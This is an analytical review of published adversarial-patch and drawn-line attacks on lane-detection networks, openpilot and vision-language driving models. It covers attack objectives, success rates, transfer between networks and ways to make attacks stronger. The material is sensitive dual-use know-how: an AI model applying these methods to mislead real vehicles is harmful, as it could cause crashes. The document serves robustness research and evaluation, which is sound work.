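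The published accuracy figures overstate the trade-off. Sato and Chen list PolyLaneNet at 88.62%, compared with 95.63% to 96.53% for the others, but its figure is the validation result of a network trained on only part of the available data. After training on the validation images as well, PolyLaneNet reached 93.36% on the official test images, which leaves a gap of about two to three points.

In Sato and Chen's own image test the gap was much larger: PolyLaneNet scored 72% and the others 87% to 94%. This test counted only the two lines of the ego lane, so it is more relevant to steering than the published scores. Despite its lower accuracy, PolyLaneNet led to no worse driving on unattacked roads. Its E2E-LD of 0.20 m was in the middle of the other detectors' range of 0.18 m to 0.21 m, and its benign failure rate was the lowest. If there is a trade-off, it is between robustness and precision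 in the image, and some of that precision didn't affect the driving.

Four detectors are also too few to establish a general trade-off. SCNN, UltraFast and LaneATT have similar published accuracy but differ widely under attack, with average deviations from 0.48 m to 0.72 m.

Further training of PolyLaneNet provides better evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because it compares the same network before and after. Both accuracy and deviation under attack increased. This result is also consistent with PolyLaneNet having learned a strong tendency to predict straight lines, then relying on it less after seeing the new roads.

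### Weaker attacks

Sato and Chen may have found PolyLaneNet hard to mislead partly because their attacks didn't suit it. The attacks optimize the expected road center, which depends only on the average position of the lines and can be a poor predictor of where PolyLaneNet will steer the car.

In the toy disturbance, the straight line moves 18 pixels to the right on average, which an attacker pushing right would count as progress. Seen from above, however, the line leads left. This mismatch could explain some of the 12 cases in which the white-box patch moved the car past the threshold only in the wrong direction.

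The objective also leaves out PolyLaneNet's confidence scores. Pushing the confidence of a real line below 0.5 would remove the line, but the gradients of the expected road center don't show how close a patch is to doing this. An attack that targeted the confidence as well as the coefficients might work better, though nobody appears to have tried it on PolyLaneNet.

The drawn-line results are direct evidence that the search for lines to attack PolyLaneNet was poor. Lines found for LaneATT threw PolyLaneNet off course almost twice as often as lines found for PolyLaneNet itself. Sato and Chen conclude that PolyLaneNet is also vulnerable to drawn lines, but its robustness makes effective ones harder to find.

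Being harder to attack helps somewhat in practice against an attacker who can only query the model, but it offers little protection if the attacker can compute a line on another network and reuse it. A fairer test of the white-box patch would use an objective based on how much the path bends, tune the settings for PolyLaneNet, and restart the optimization several times from different patterns.

Smoothness is the least convincing of the four explanations on current evidence. The poor search explains at least part of PolyLaneNet's lead against drawn lines. Its lead against the white-box patch probably comes more from low sensitivity and a preference for straight lines, which may be two aspects of the same thing.

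### Later curve-fitting detectors

Newer detectors of this kind have narrowed the accuracy gap. LSTR predicts polynomials with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image, and accounts for the camera's geometry. BézierLaneNet, introduced in *Rethinking Efficient Lane Detection via Curve Modeling* (2022), describes each line with a Bézier curve. In Wu and colleagues' compilation of TuSimple results, LSTR has 96.18% accuracy and the better version of BézierLaneNet 95.65%, compared with PolyLaneNet's 93.36%.

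This makes them good candidates for testing the explanations above. If LSTR resisted a patch as well as PolyLaneNet did, low accuracy would be unlikely to explain the resistance. If LSTR did no better than SCNN, PolyLaneNet's resistance would seem specific to one imprecise network rather than a general property of curve fitting. There appears to be no published test of LSTR or BézierLaneNet against a printed road patch or a drawn line.

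BézierLaneNet would also show whether it matters how a curve is parametrised. It predicts four control points, P₀ to P₃, and the line follows

position(t) = (1 − t)³ P₀ + 3t(1 − t)² P₁ + 3t²(1 − t) P₂ + t³ P₃,

as t goes from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. Moving P₀ by 60 pixels moves the middle of the line by only 7.5 pixels and leaves the far end where it was. Errors can therefore stay more local than in PolyLaneNet, though the line remains just as smooth.

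Both newer detectors propose many more curves than there are lane lines and keep those with high scores, which could make them vulnerable in a way that PolyLaneNet is not. Wu and colleagues found that most of the 50 curves BézierLaneNet proposed for one image had unreasonable shapes or positions. On an ordinary road, these curves usually score too low to be kept. A patch would only have to raise the score of one bad curve, much as it might make LaneATT switch to a tilted candidate.

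## Openpilot: predicting lane lines and a driving path

Sato and Chen group openpilot's driving model with PolyLaneNet, the detector that best resisted attack in their comparison. But nearly every road patch attack that Sato and colleagues tried on openpilot succeeded, which is hard to explain if predicting smooth curves makes a lane detector robust.

The main tests used openpilot 0.7.0, which comma.ai released in December 2019. Its model differed from PolyLaneNet in several ways, and the attack also differed from the one used on PolyLaneNet.

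### Three lines and a memory

For each frame, the model took in the new camera image and 512 numbers that one of its middle layers had produced for the previous frame. Lane lines change little in the 50 milliseconds between frames, so reusing these numbers should make the output steadier.

The model then produced three lines, as seen from above: the left lane line, the right lane line and a driving path, which is its prediction of where a human would drive. Each line had 192 points, spaced one metre apart along the road. Every point had a sideways position and an uncertainty, and every line had one confidence score, which makes

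(192 × 2 + 1) × 3 = 1,155 numbers per frame.

Openpilot fitted a cubic polynomial to each line and steered along a weighted average of the predicted path and the lane centre. In simplified form,

desired path = w × lane centre + (1 − w) × predicted path,

where w lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the model's confidence in each.

Suppose a patch bends both detected lane lines, so that the lane centre 30 m ahead moves 1 m to the left, but doesn't affect the predicted path. The desired path then moves 90 cm at that distance if w is 0.9, but only 30 cm if w is 0.3. The predicted path could therefore limit the shift if it had enough weight and the patch didn't bend it too. In those years, openpilot used the predicted path mainly where the lane lines were unclear. The attack redraws the real markings on top of the patch, so w probably stayed high.

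comma.ai had a good reason not to steer by the predicted path alone. A model trained only to predict what human drivers do next learns that a car in a straight lane carries on straight. It makes the same prediction when the car is 10 cm off-centre, so the car never steers back and small errors build up.

### The lane-bending objective

Because openpilot's controller had no usable gradient, Sato and colleagues optimized the slope of the desired path instead of the steering angle. A controller that follows a path bending left has to steer left. Their lane-bending objective adds up the slope at every point d ahead of the car and in every frame t:

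bend = Σₜ Σ_d (slope of the desired path in frame t at point d).

The attacker raises this total to send the car left and lowers it to send the car right. The path in each frame depends on earlier images as well as the current one, so the calculation also includes the model's memory.

A path of 20 points spaced one metre apart scores 0 if it runs parallel to the lane but half a metre to the left, because its slope is zero everywhere. If the path instead veers away by 5 cm per metre, it scores 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is also roughly how many metres it has strayed by the far end. A parallel shift therefore doesn't raise this objective, though it does change the expected road center used in Sato and Chen's comparison.

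The gradient has to pass from the path back through the cubic fit to the individual points, which is possible because a least-squares fit is a fixed sequence of matrix operations. When Sato and colleagues write out this step, they compute the path as the unweighted average of the two fitted lane lines and leave out the predicted path. The attack therefore seems to have targeted only the lane lines. The results don't show whether the predicted path bent along with them or had too little weight to matter.

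### How quickly the car left its lane

The first results came from *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), which tested a patch 3.6 m wide and 36 m long in three highway scenarios, two recorded and one simulated. An attack counted as successful once the car had moved 0.745 m sideways, which took 0.9 seconds at 78 mph, 1.0 seconds at 65 mph and 1.3 seconds at 45 mph.

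These times are close to the shortest possible. A typical family car steering at openpilot's limit of 0.25° per command from the first instant would move that far in about 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 seconds, and all three attacks took roughly a quarter longer. The time to success therefore depends mostly on the car's speed and steering limit, and is of little use for comparing two detectors once a patch has thoroughly misled both.

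### The 80-scenario test

For the full study, Sato and colleagues chose 40 ten-second clips from comma2k19, half on highways and half on local roads, and tried to steer the car both left and right in each one. To succeed, an attack had to move the car a set distance within 2.5 seconds. That distance was 0.735 m on highways, as in the later comparison, but only 0.285 m on local roads, because a 2.7 m lane leaves a car much less room.

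They repeated the test at three levels of disguise:

| Average brightness change | Success rate | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 97.5% | 0.903 s |
| 3.3% | 100% | 0.887 s |
| 7.1% | 100% | 0.886 s |

Even the faintest pattern failed in only two of the 80 scenarios. The averages leave out those two failures, but they hardly matter.

The patches also worked when the car's approach differed from the one the attacker had planned for. Sato and colleagues started the simulated car from 27 positions spanning almost the full width of the lane, and the success rate never fell below 88%. When they added random errors that put the car an average of 1 m away from its expected positions, the rate was still 95%.

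Shortening the patch weakened the attack more. The next table compares the attack with two simpler ones that used the same area of road: a patch prepared for many possible views without simulating the drift, and a drawn line 10 cm wide.

| Length of the attacked area | 12 m | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty road patch | 66% | 83% | 91% | 100% |
| Patch without simulated drift | 0% | 9% | 21% | 50% |
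| Drawn line | 3% | 14% | 31% | 54% |

For the drawn line, Sato and colleagues tried every straight line between a set of points along the near edge of the area and a set along the far edge, then kept the one that worked best. The attack still failed in nearly half the scenarios at the full length, so Openpilot was clearly more vulnerable to some things on the road than to others.

They also showed 100 people online still images of the road as the car approached the patch, and asked whether they would take over the steering. Two and a half seconds before the attack would have succeeded, fewer than 15% chose to take over for the two fainter patterns, about the same as for a plain grey patch. Looking at still images is a poor substitute for driving, but the result suggests that the pattern itself didn't cause much alarm.

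Sato and colleagues tested simple ways of cleaning up the camera image: JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels, added noise, blurring and an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds the image. Strong settings reduced the attack's success but also made openpilot leave its lane on unpatched roads. At settings mild enough to avoid this, the attack still worked in 99% to 100% of scenarios.

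### Older versions of the model

No other production system had public code, so Sato and colleagues tested how general the attack was by running it against two older openpilot models, with new patches for each.

| Version | Weights | Layers | Type of memory | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5.9 | 1.6 million | 49 | Simple recurrent layer | 100% | 0.919 s |
| 0.6.6 | 4.2 million | 124 | Gated recurrent unit | 90% | 0.940 s |
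| 0.7.0 | about 3.8 million | about 116 | Gated recurrent unit | 100% | 0.887 s |

Version 0.7.0 uses a gated recurrent unit, which can retain information over more frames than the simpler memory in version 0.5.9. This might have helped the model ignore a brief disturbance, but the attack succeeded 100% of the time against both versions, so the test couldn't detect a modest benefit.

The attack failed against version 0.6.6 in eight of the 80 scenarios but never failed against the other two versions, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The main structural difference between 0.6.6 and 0.7.0 was 0.6.6's use of batch normalization, which rescales the values passing through a network. Sato and colleagues suspect that this helped, although they note that other research has found that it makes networks less robust. Version 0.6.6 was also the largest of the three. The attack settings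 may also have suited it less well, because the researchers had chosen them on version 0.7.0. Retraining one model with and without batch normalization would be a much better test of their suspicion.

Patches made for one version had an average success rate of 63% against the other two. That is slightly below the 66% for patches made on UltraFast, the lowest transfer rate in the four-detector comparison, even though all three openpilot models came from the same company. An update to the model could therefore stop some patches made for the previous version from working, but an attacker with the new model could make new ones.

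### A printed patch, a simulator and a real car

The 80 scenarios used patches that software had pasted into recorded images. To test a printed patch, Sato and colleagues placed openpilot's camera device in front of their 1:12 scale model of the road. The patch changed openpilot's steering command from 0.9° to the right to 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° they had calculated.

The effect persisted across 12 lighting conditions, from 15 to 1,210 lux, and 45 camera positions. In every case, openpilot's steering command was at least 20° to the left. This was partly because the camera adjusted its exposure, which kept the image at a similar brightness. But 1,210 lux is only as bright as an overcast midday. Bright sunlight is nearly 100 times stronger, and glare or hard shadows could change how a patch looks. The camera also stood still, so the experiment tested single views rather than a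 whole drive.

The second experiment used LGSVL, a driving simulator that models the car's physics and the contact between tyres and road. Openpilot 0.6.6 drove towards a patch 70 m long, nearly twice the usual length. The car hit a concrete barrier on the left on a simulated highway at 65 mph, and an oncoming truck on a local road at 45 mph. The attack succeeded from all 18 starting positions on both roads, whereas without a patch the car stayed within 2 cm of its course. These runs included the full loop between camera and steering, and the car behaved much more realistically than in the simple motion model, but the road images were artificial.

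In the third experiment, Sato and colleagues installed openpilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it at about 28 mph on a dead-end road, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. They changed the software to replace the model's output with lane lines recorded during a simulated attack, rather than putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten normal ones.

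This trial provides no evidence about the lane detector, because the attack bypassed it. The false lines also continued regardless of the camera's view, so the trial skipped the hardest part of a real attack, which is to keep misleading the model as the view changes. It does show that the rest of the system did not stop the car. Openpilot's lane departure warning did not go off because it relied on the same false lines. Toyota's forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency braking never activated. Cardboard reflects radar poorly, so the braking might have worked better with a solid obstacle.

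Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they never drove a real car over a real patch. They had no private test track, and openpilot would not engage below 28 mph. There is some evidence for each step from the patch to the crash, but no experiment tested all the steps together.

### Why was PolyLaneNet so much harder to attack?

In Sato and Chen's comparison, the white-box patch sent PolyLaneNet's car in the intended direction in 48% of cases. A very similar patch succeeded about twice as often against openpilot. Sato and Chen classify both models as curve fitting, but that category seems to be a poor predictor of robustness. The two success rates also don't seem to measure the same thing.

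The category is the easier part to question. PolyLaneNet predicts four coefficients for each line, so its output is always a cubic. Openpilot's model predicted 192 separate positions, and the software then fitted a cubic to them. This made it closer to UltraFast, which also predicts a position at each of many fixed distances along the line. The attack succeeded even though openpilot steered by the smooth, fitted curve. Smoothing can remove a kink, but the lane-bending objective is a long, gradual bend, which a cubic can represent well.

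Part of the gap comes from how the studies counted successes. Sato and colleagues measured how far the patch moved the car from the path it took without the patch, and they don't mention requiring it to go in the intended direction. If they counted both directions, the comparable figure for PolyLaneNet is its untargeted rate of 78%. The gap is then 22 percentage points or less, much smaller than a factor of two.

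The easier threshold on local roads can't explain the gap. At two of the three levels of disguise, the attack on openpilot succeeded in all 80 scenarios, including the 40 on highways, where the threshold was 0.735 m, the same as in the comparison.

The objective is a more likely cause, because the lane-bending objective targets the path the car follows, whereas the expected road center can improve without steering PolyLaneNet's car in the intended direction. Sato and colleagues also kept adjusting each patch until the simulated car had strayed far enough, while the comparison used 200 rounds for every detector.

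The drawn-line results partly support this explanation, because the drawn-line attack on openpilot didn't use the lane-bending objective. At full length, it succeeded in 54% of scenarios. In the comparison, the drawn line pushed PolyLaneNet off course in either direction in 48% of cases, well below the 78% for the white-box patch. The two models look about equally vulnerable to this cruder attack. However, the openpilot figure includes local roads, and Sato and colleagues don't report highway results separately, so openpilot's rate on highways alone could have been considerably lower.

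The difference in output geometry probably also matters. Openpilot's model output lines in metres as seen from above, so a change in its output corresponded directly to a change in the path. PolyLaneNet outputs lines in the driver's view, so an attack that weights all image heights equally will partly optimize for changes that have little effect on steering.

Training data may also have contributed. comma.ai recorded comma2k19 with openpilot's own camera device, so the images were familiar to openpilot's model. PolyLaneNet had learned from TuSimple's images and tended to predict straight lines. It lost its lead in robustness after further training on comma2k19, so familiarity with these roads may have made it follow the visible evidence more closely, including false evidence.

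The remaining difference is memory. Information from earlier frames could outweigh one misleading image, or it could carry an error forward into frames where the patch is less effective. All three openpilot models had some form of memory and PolyLaneNet has none, so the existing results can't separate the effect of memory from the effects of the other differences.

Swapping the attack objectives between the two detectors would be the most direct test of how much the objectives matter. Researchers could project PolyLaneNet's lines into a top-down view and optimize the patch to bend the resulting path, which needs no new training or recordings. They could also attack openpilot 0.7.0 using the expected road center as the objective. If PolyLaneNet's failure rate rose close to openpilot's, or openpilot's fell close to PolyLaneNet's, the objective would account for most of the gap.

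### Steering without lane lines

comma.ai has since removed the part of openpilot that the attack targeted. In March 2021 it released a model that could steer well without using lane lines, at first as an option that drivers had to turn on. In July 2022 this became the default, and the positions of lane lines no longer affected the steering at all. *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (2022), an independent study that rebuilt parts of openpilot, describes a single network that predicts the car's trajectory directly from camera images.

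To make this possible, comma.ai had to train the model to recover when the car drifted. It did this in a simulator that warped each frame of recorded video to show what the camera would have seen from a slightly different position, treating the whole scene as flat. Sato and colleagues used essentially the same method to compute their patches. At first, the model relied on detecting how the image had been warped instead of using the road itself. comma.ai reduced this by limiting how much information could pass from the image-processing part of the network to the part that plans the path.

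In *Imitation Learning*, comma.ai's founder (geohot, 2023) wrote that the company called lanes its "original sin" and still used them in the software that produced the correct answers for training.

The newer versions also replaced the training simulator. In 2025, *openpilot 0.10* introduced training with a world model, a neural network that predicts what the camera will see next and how the car should move. In that version, the world model provided the plans, while the video still came from warped recordings. In *openpilot 0.11*, the world model generates both. comma.ai released 0.11 on 17 March 2026, according to kvynlim's *comma.ai openpilot*.

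The driving policy in this version is a small transformer that uses the last two seconds of driving and outputs actions for the car. Another network still predicts lane lines and road edges, but *openpilot 0.11* states that these are only for display. A patch that distorts the displayed lines would therefore not necessarily change the car's path.

The car may still be vulnerable to patches. The lane-bending objective was a workaround for a controller with no usable gradient. If a model outputs the steering action, an attacker with its weights can optimize a patch to change that action directly. Sato and colleagues point out that earlier attacks did this to end-to-end driving models, which go straight from images to steering.

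Some of the changes could make an attack harder. During training, comma.ai adds steering errors, delays and other noise, so the policy learns to bring the car back after a disturbance. This might help the car return to its lane after passing a patch. But unlike this random noise, a patch pushes the car in the same direction frame after frame, and the policy might misjudge where the lane is for as long as the patch is in view.

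Sato and colleagues tested openpilot only up to version 0.7.0, so their results don't show how the current policy would respond. Researchers could check this by computing a patch against the current policy's steering output and applying it to the same highway recordings. Reusing the old patches would show little, because they already lost much of their effect between earlier versions that were far more alike.

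### Patches against vision-language driving models

Adversarial patches have also misled other driving models that have no lane-line step. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) attacked three vision-language models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the driving simulator CARLA. These models take in camera images and describe in words the scene and what the car should do.

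The highway test is the most relevant to lane centering. A car travelled at 85 km/h in the right-hand lane, with a concrete barrier beside it and a billboard near the road. The attacker replaced the billboard's advertisement with a 2 m by 1 m patch meant to make the model recommend turning right, towards the barrier. The search for this patch used natural evolution strategies, as in Sato and Chen's black-box attack, but scored patches by how close the model's answer was in meaning to a chosen sentence about turning right.

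| Model | Frames with the unsafe recommendation | Barrier mentioned without the patch | Barrier mentioned with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 79.2% | 88.5% | 47.9% |
| OmniDrive | 75.6% | 91.2% | 58.3% |
| LeapVAD | 81.7% | 87.4% | 52.1% |

Across this test and a second one at a pedestrian crossing, the models made unsafe recommendations in only 3.8% to 6.3% of frames without an attack. Fernandez and colleagues also sampled a frame every half second and found that the models typically repeated the unsafe recommendation for six to eight frames in a row, or roughly three seconds or more.

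The patch did more than hide the barrier. If the percentages in the table cover the same frames, each model's output must have included both a mention of the barrier and a recommendation to turn towards it in at least a quarter of them. Correct perception evidently does not guarantee a safe decision in a driving model that combines the two in one network.

These patches also weren't on the road. The 2019 openpilot model used an image cropped to the road surface, which would have removed much of the roadside. A model that uses the whole scene can draw on evidence beyond the lane markings, but an attacker also has more places to put a patch.

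The results can't be compared with those for openpilot or the four lane detectors. Fernandez and colleagues counted recommendations instead of measuring distance, so it is unknown how far any of these cars would have moved before a later frame corrected the error. The models produce text, while openpilot's policy is a much smaller network that outputs driving actions. The tests also included no lane-detecting system as a control, so they can't show whether removing the lane-line step makes a car more or less vulnerable.

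The tests give another reason for caution about ranking designs. Over both tests combined, attack success rates against the three models lay between 73.5% and 76.0%, too close to separate given margins of about three points. On the highway, the attack succeeded most often against LeapVAD, yet Fernandez and colleagues call it the most robust of the three because it did best at the distances where the car has to decide what to do. The attack succeeded least often on the highway against OmniDrive, which did worst at those distances.

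## Does the ranking of the detectors hold up?

PolyLaneNet was the hardest of the four detectors to attack in Sato and Chen's driving tests, and LaneATT was the easiest. These results don't establish a general ranking of the designs, because the order changes with the measure, and PolyLaneNet's lead shrinks or disappears when researchers reuse attacks made for other detectors or train all four on more familiar roads.

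The table ranks the detectors under the white-box patch, where 1 is the most robust. Image accuracy comes from the image test, targeted success from the highway test, and E2E-LD from the one-second test.

| | Attacked image accuracy | Targeted success | E2E-LD | E2E-LD after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyLaneNet | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SCNN | 1 | 3= | 2 | 1 |
| UltraFast | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| LaneATT | 3 | 3= | 4 | 4 |

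Some of these rankings depend on small gaps. UltraFast ranks second for targeted success only because the patch worked against it in one fewer case than against SCNN and LaneATT. LaneATT's last place for E2E-LD is more secure, since its car strayed 14 cm further than the next worst before retraining and 9 cm further afterward.

### Why image scores and driving results disagree

In their 2021 preprint, Sato and Chen call the driving results "totally the opposite" of the image scores. This is nearly true for the black-box patch. LaneATT had the best accuracy and the worst targeted result, PolyLaneNet had the reverse, and SCNN and UltraFast were second and third on both measures. Under the white-box patch, the two rankings differed but were not opposite. SCNN fell from first to joint last, and UltraFast rose from last to second.

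Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different roads, because the image test used TuSimple images and the highway test used comma2k19 recordings. In the one-second test, Sato and Chen measured accuracy and deviation on the same clips. There, SCNN ranks first in accuracy under attack, followed by UltraFast, PolyLaneNet and LaneATT. The order by E2E-LD is the same if PolyLaneNet is left out.

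After retraining, the two rankings differ only in the last two places, where UltraFast and LaneATT were two points apart in accuracy. The disagreement on these clips therefore mostly concerns PolyLaneNet before retraining.

The 20-pixel tolerance only partly explains why accuracy undervalued PolyLaneNet. Sato and Chen also measured the distance between the detected and true lines as seen from above, which needs no tolerance, and PolyLaneNet still came second worst under attack. They attribute this to points far from the car, which have the largest detection errors but matter least for steering.

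### Does accuracy predict how far the car strays?

A score could rank the detectors wrongly and still show which clips a given detector will drive badly on. Sato and Chen tested this by correlating each score with E2E-LD over the 100 clips for each detector separately. A correlation of 1 or −1 means the points lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The table shows averages over the four detectors.

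| Correlation with E2E-LD | No attack | White-box patch |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.60 | −0.14 |
| Distance between lines, seen from above | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PSLD | 0.59 | 0.95 |

Without an attack, accuracy correlates negatively with E2E-LD. E2E-LD measures how far the car strays, so the car stayed closer to the centre on clips where the detector was more accurate, as it should if the accuracy score is useful. Sato and Chen instead treat the negative correlation as a warning that recent gains in accuracy may have made driving worse. PSLD is also a deviation, and it correlates positively with E2E-LD, so the sign of E2E-LD wasn't reversed in the calculation.

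On unattacked roads, accuracy therefore predicted the car's deviation about as well as PSLD did, but under attack it predicted very little. The strongest correlation, −0.27 for PolyLaneNet, accounts for about 7% of the variation between clips. After retraining, none of the four detectors' correlations was statistically distinguishable from zero. Sato and Chen also tried tolerances from 5 to 50 pixels and a range of F1 thresholds, but no setting solved the problem.

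Speed probably explains part of this, because it limits how far a misled car can stray in one second, and image accuracy doesn't take speed into account.

PSLD's correlation of 0.95 with E2E-LD under attack is less impressive than it looks. To calculate PSLD for each frame of an attacked run, Sato and Chen first simulated the attack up to the previous frame. The car had often drifted by then, and PSLD measures distance from the lane centre, so it includes drift that also counts towards E2E-LD. The calculation also needs the slow frame-by-frame simulation that PSLD was meant to replace.

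### Attacks made for other detectors

The transfer results are the best available check on whether the attacks on PolyLaneNet were strong enough. The table shows Sato and Chen's untargeted success rates for each attack in the highway test against each of the four detectors. Bold marks attacks made for the detector in that column.

| Attack | Made on | LaneATT | SCNN | UltraFast | PolyLaneNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
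| White-box patch | LaneATT | **98%** | 90% | 93% | 88% |
| | SCNN | 88% | **98%** | 88% | 78% |
| | UltraFast | 73% | 78% | **90%** | 48% |
| | PolyLaneNet | 95% | 88% | 85% | **78%** |
| Black-box patch | LaneATT | **88%** | 73% | 75% | 38% |
| | SCNN | 95% | **75%** | 78% | 38% |
| | UltraFast | 93% | 80% | **48% or 93%** | 38% |
| | PolyLaneNet | 95% | 75% | 65% | **43%** |
| Drawn line | LaneATT | **95%** | 73% | 90% | 90% |
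| | SCNN | 85% | **70%** | 83% | 70% |
| | UltraFast | 90% | 83% | **93%** | 63% |
| | PolyLaneNet | 58% | 53% | 48% | **48%** |

One cell has two values because the sources conflict. In the 2021 preprint, Sato and Chen give 93% in their transfer figure and 48% in their table of success rates. The 2022 workshop paper has 48% in both places, but that can't be right because it is below the targeted rate. The 93% could also be a copying error, since it is the same as UltraFast's figure for the drawn line. The choice determines whether UltraFast is second best or worst against the black-box patch, but it doesn't affect the argument below.

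White-box patches made on LaneATT sent PolyLaneNet off course in 88% of cases, compared with 78% for patches made on PolyLaneNet itself. For drawn lines, the figures are 90% and 48%.

If the direct attacks were close to the strongest possible, a patch computed on LaneATT should not damage PolyLaneNet more than one computed on PolyLaneNet itself. All the patches had the same size, position and colour limits, so an attacker working on PolyLaneNet could have used any patch computed on LaneATT. That attacker also had PolyLaneNet's weights. A good search would have found a pattern at least as damaging as the LaneATT patch, so the direct result is only a lower limit on how vulnerable PolyLaneNet is.

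For the patch, the counts are 35 cases against 31, a difference that could be chance. But a direct attack should do clearly better, as it did against SCNN, where patches made on SCNN reached 98% and patches made on other detectors reached at most 90%. For drawn lines, the counts are 36 cases against 19, a difference far too large to be chance.

The lines found using PolyLaneNet were the weakest against all four detectors, with success rates of only 48% to 58%, so the search for them evidently went badly. Patches made on PolyLaneNet worked much better, misleading the other three detectors in 85% to 95% of cases. PolyLaneNet's good result against drawn lines therefore mostly reflects poor lines, while its result against the patch probably reflects both some real resistance and an imperfect attack.

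An attacker who can choose among all these attacks would use the most effective one for each detector. The highest rate in each column is 98% (39 of 40 cases) for LaneATT and SCNN, 93% (37 cases) for UltraFast and 90% (36 cases) for PolyLaneNet, so PolyLaneNet's lead over the worst detectors shrinks to three cases. An attacker who picked the best pattern for each stretch of road would do at least as well.

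Other parts of the table still favour PolyLaneNet, which has the lowest rate or shares it in 11 of the 12 rows. The exception is the set of lines made on LaneATT, which misled SCNN less often than PolyLaneNet. Patches made on UltraFast pushed PolyLaneNet off course in 48% of cases, compared with 73% for LaneATT and 78% for SCNN. All three detectors faced the same patches, which were made for none of them, so a search that happened to suit one detector better can't explain the difference.

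The replays also count deviations in either direction, whereas PolyLaneNet's clearest lead was in targeted success. A patch meant to push LaneATT to the left may have pushed PolyLaneNet to the right. The direction matters to an attacker who wants to send a car into oncoming traffic, but much less to a driver who would hit something on either side.

In the supplement to the 2022 metric paper, Sato and Chen note that the steering controller is the only part of the PSLD calculation without usable gradients. They suggest replacing it with a differentiable controller, so that a lane detector could learn directly to keep the car near the centre. An attacker could use the same controller to compute patches that push the car away from the centre, which would avoid the weaknesses of the expected road center.

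In the preprint, Sato and Chen mention hiding or encrypting a detector's weights as a defence. This alone would have given LaneATT, SCNN and UltraFast little protection, because white-box patches made for another network still worked against them in 73% to 95% of cases. However, all four networks were trained on TuSimple images, which probably helped the patches transfer. A manufacturer with its own private training data might be better protected.

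### Retraining on comma2k19

To see how much the switch from TuSimple images to comma2k19 recordings mattered, Sato and Chen fine-tuned each detector for ten epochs on 100 other comma2k19 clips. They used openpilot's lane detections as labels, so no one had to label the clips by hand. They then repeated the one-second test.

| | Unattacked accuracy, before → after | Unattacked E2E-LD, before → after | Attacked E2E-LD, before → after |
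|---|---|---|---|
| PolyLaneNet | 78% → 93% | 0.20 → 0.13 m | 0.38 → 0.54 m |
| SCNN | 93% → 93% | 0.21 → 0.20 m | 0.48 → 0.52 m |
| UltraFast | 92% → 92% | 0.18 → 0.18 m | 0.58 → 0.62 m |
| LaneATT | 89% → 93% | 0.21 → 0.14 m | 0.72 → 0.71 m |

Although PolyLaneNet improved the most on ordinary roads, its performance under attack worsened more than any other detector's. Its average deviation with the patch rose by 16 cm, from 10 cm less than SCNN's to 2 cm more.

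In the supplement's text, Sato and Chen nevertheless write that their observations are consistent and that PolyLaneNet is still the most robust. Their E2E-LD figures don't support this. PolyLaneNet does still rank first on PSLD, at 0.55 m compared with 0.61 m for SCNN, which may be what they meant. But they designed PSLD as a substitute for E2E-LD that is easier to compute, so E2E-LD should count for more when the two conflict.

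SCNN's lead is also larger than 2 cm when measured by how much the patch increased average deviation. The increase was 0.32 m for SCNN, 0.41 m for PolyLaneNet and only slightly more, 0.44 m, for UltraFast. SCNN's lead over PolyLaneNet is larger on this measure because PolyLaneNet now drove better without a patch.

Sato and Chen conclude that the extra training improves ordinary driving and harms robustness. That fits PolyLaneNet well, but the other three detectors changed by no more than 4 cm under attack, and LaneATT became much better on ordinary roads without getting worse under attack.

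For anyone choosing a detector for a car, the results after retraining are arguably more relevant, because a manufacturer would normally train on images from its own cameras. But the evidence is limited, because the extra training used few clips and the test clips came from the same set of drives. Sato and Chen also didn't report repeating the drawn-line attack or the 2.5-second highway test with the retrained detectors.

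### How much could be chance?

The white-box patch achieved its targeted result against SCNN and LaneATT in 31 of 40 cases and against PolyLaneNet in 19, or 78% and 48%. Sato and Chen give no margins of error for these rates. For a success rate p in n cases, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The intervals are about 62% to 88% for the higher rate and 33% to 63% for the lower one. They are wide and overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference between the rates is about 10 to 50 percentage points. That range excludes zero, so PolyLaneNet probably did better against these particular attacks.

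These intervals treat the 40 cases as independent. If the second attack on each recording added no information, the interval for the difference would widen to about 1 to 59 points. Comparing the detectors recording by recording could be more precise, because they were all tested on the same roads, but the papers report only totals, not the result of each run.

Picking the best of four detectors after seeing the results tends to exaggerate its lead, because good luck is one reason a detector comes first. Luck is unlikely to fully explain PolyLaneNet's lead, though, because all three attacks succeeded least often against it, and it also led in the one-second test before retraining.

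Sato and Chen report the average E2E-LD over 100 clips, but not how much it varied between clips. If the standard deviation were 0.3 m, which is plausible given the range of speeds, each average would have a standard error of 3 cm, and the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 4 cm. SCNN's 2 cm lead after retraining could then easily be due to chance, but PolyLaneNet's original 10 cm lead would probably be real. Sato and Chen released their code and dataset, so other researchers could calculate the standard errors instead of relying on this guess.

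### One network for each design

More recordings would narrow these intervals, but the results would still describe only four particular networks. Sato and Chen tested one network for each design, and the networks differ in much more than their output.

Each has a different backbone, training loss and training method, so PolyLaneNet's polynomials are only one possible reason for its lead.

Two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting weights, can respond differently to an attack. Sato and Chen tested only one set of weights per detector in the main comparison, so nobody knows how large this variation is. If it is as large as the gaps between the designs, retraining the same detectors could change the ranking.

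The detectors' failure rates also differed without an attack, at 5% for PolyLaneNet and 20% to 30% for the others. A detector that is already unsteady on a recording may swerve at any new mark on the road, and that would count as a successful attack.

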